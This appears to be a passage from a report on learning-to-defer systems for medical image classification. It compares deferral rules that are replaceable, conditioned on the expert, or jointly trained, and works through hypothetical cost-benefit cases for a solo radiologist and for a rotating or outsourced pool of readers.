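In the example, a replaceable rule needs about 1,000 readings from each expert. Its main advantage is that the classifier never changes, so the hospital can discard a bad rule without losing anything else. Soen and colleagues compared several ways of fitting a rule over a frozen classifier, with other networks as the experts. On clean data, all of them performed about as well as deferring based on the classifier's confidence. On skin images with a specialist as the second decider, confidence and one of the fitted rules did extremely badly. A different fitted rule did well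 on the skin images but failed on tissue images with a specialist. A hospital should therefore test the fitted rule itself on held-out cases, because good results on one task are weak evidence that a method will work on another.

Conditioning the rule on the expert reduces the readings needed for each change of expert to about 50, but the hospital first has to collect decisions from enough experts to train the system, unless a simple count is enough. Tailor and colleagues showed the benefit in a small simulation with experts who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases. A rule fitted to their average deferred the same region to everyone, which was too much for the worst expert and too little for the best. The conditioned rule never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best a whole cluster of ambiguous cases. For an expert with no readings, Tailor and colleagues suggest keeping a second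 system fitted to the average expert.

This design fails when it has the wrong person's description. With exact knowledge of experts 1 and 2, the right description gains 2.5 points over the threshold on average, and the wrong one loses 4.5. By the break-even formula, the system has to identify the expert correctly in more than 64% of cases. A description can also go out of date even for the same person, so Tailor and colleagues recommend using recent decisions.

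Joint specialisation scores two points higher than a general classifier with a replaceable deferral rule when expert 1 is available. It scores three points lower after refitting for a different expert, or when no expert is available. Specialisation is therefore better overall only if expert 1 is available for more than 3 / (2 + 3) = 60% of cases.

Alves and colleagues reject joint training as impractical because the system performs worse when people are absent and the classifier has to decide the cases meant for them. They train the classifier separately and enter each person's capacity only when the system assigns a batch of cases, so days off and schedule changes require no retraining. Their argument is somewhat weaker if the hospital switches to a saved general classifier when the expert is away, although the hospital must then maintain two classifiers.

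### A solo specialist in a long-term post

A hypothetical department sends all its deferred images to one radiologist, who resembles expert 1. The department handles 10,000 images a year, and someone like expert 2 covers for her during eight weeks of leave and other absence.

Published turnover figures suggest that such a person may stay for years. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the share of US radiologists who changed practice each year rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022. The figure counts moves between organisations and excludes retirement (Imaging Technology News, 2026). If departures of all kinds held constant at an assumed 11% a year, the average stay would be about nine years. But these figures cover all radiologists, and solo specialists may differ. Turnover was also higher among radiologists with fewer years of practice.

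Nine years is far longer than any refitting delay, so her resignation hardly affects the decision. Her absences matter more. She is present for 44 of 52 weeks, or 85% of the time, which is above the break-even share of 71%. Running the tailored rule all year gains 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 5, or about 0.9 points. Switching to the threshold whenever she is away raises the gain to 1.7 points, which prevents about 77 more errors a year on 10,000 images.

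Switching matters even more when the specialist works part-time. If she handled only 70% of cases, a rule that never changed would lose slightly on average, while one that switched would gain 1.4 points.

The department can collect most of the data it needs by starting with the confidence threshold. Over three months, the threshold sends her about 1,000 images from groups B and C. She would have read these anyway, and they are the cases on which the two rules might differ. With about 500 readings from each group, the standard error of her accuracy is about one percentage point on B and two on C, which is enough to find that she is more accurate than the model on B but not on C. The data include no images from group A, so if the department suspected she was better than the model there, it would have to send her some of those as well.

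The reference labels are the larger expense. If three other radiologists label each of the 1,000 images, they do 3,000 extra readings. No published cost per labelled image was available, so this estimate assumes three minutes per reading, or 150 hours in total. AuntMinnie's *The state of radiology* gives a median US wage of at least $115 an hour for 2023 and an annual base salary of $473,000 for 2024, which is about $237 an hour over an assumed 2,000 hours. The labels would cost between $17,000 and $36,000. If each reading is again treated as equivalent to 0.02 errors, the labels are equivalent to 60 errors. On the same basis, the tailored rule gains the equivalent of 0.024 errors per case, so it makes up for the labels after 2,500 cases, or three months of her presence.

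Given these numbers, the department should tailor, using a general classifier, a replaceable rule and an automatic switch to the threshold. This conclusion depends on the assumed two-point gain. If the gain were 0.2 points and the savings in reading time were the same, the department would need 10,000 cases to recover the cost of the labels, and it couldn't afford a test large enough to confirm that the gain existed.

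### A rotating or outsourced pool

Many departments have no single expert to tailor to. The average number of radiologists in a US practice rose from 9.7 in 2014 to 17.9 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). In a practice of 18 that shares the work equally, each radiologist handles under 6% of the cases. A fixed rule fitted to one of them would suit far less than the break-even share of cases unless the others had similar strengths.

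Outsourcing widens the pool further. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that the UK spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff to manage excess radiology work. Of this, £241 million went on scans read by private teleradiology companies. AuntMinnieEurope reports that more than 600 UK consultants had such a company as their main registered employer, and about 200 of them seem to work almost entirely in teleradiology.

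No turnover figure was available for these reading pools, so this section assumes that their readers change as quickly as GPs in Swedish primary care, where contracts of all types are common. *GP turnover in a multiprofessional team-based primary care system* reports a median annual turnover of 30% at health centres. At the median centre, one in five ongoing postings ended within six months.

Suppose 18 readers, half resembling expert 1 and half expert 2, share 10,000 images a year, so each covers about 556. At 30% turnover, the average reader stays 3.3 years and covers about 1,850 images. The hospital could ask each newcomer for 1,000 readings and fit a full tailored rule, or ask for 50 and count the correct ones. The table gives the benefit, in errors, over a confidence threshold once the rule is ready. This benefit includes the readings saved and subtracts the newcomer's initial readings,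 with each reading counted as 0.02 errors.

| Reader's remaining stay | 1,000 readings | 50 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −12 | +5 |
| 3.3 years | +34 | +40 |

The short set of 50 readings is better in both rows. With 1,000 readings the rule is more accurate, but each reader handles too few cases to justify the effort. At the assumed three minutes per image, 50 readings take two and a half hours and 1,000 take 50 hours. The reference labels don't change this comparison much, because every newcomer can read the same labelled images.

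The number of cases per reader matters more here than turnover. In Alves and colleagues' fraud-review simulation, four months of alerts provided about 2,900 decisions per analyst without any special labelling sessions. A pool with that much routine work per person, and a way to learn the correct answers, could support detailed individual rules even if people left every year.

Any rule that depends on the reader also requires the system to know who will read an image before it decides whether to defer. A teleradiology company may assign the reader only after it receives the image, or may not disclose who it was. The hospital could negotiate for a named reader on each shift. Otherwise, it can only use a rule for the whole pool, such as deferring groups B and C. It should then write a minimum accuracy on those groups into the contract and check a sample of the readings.
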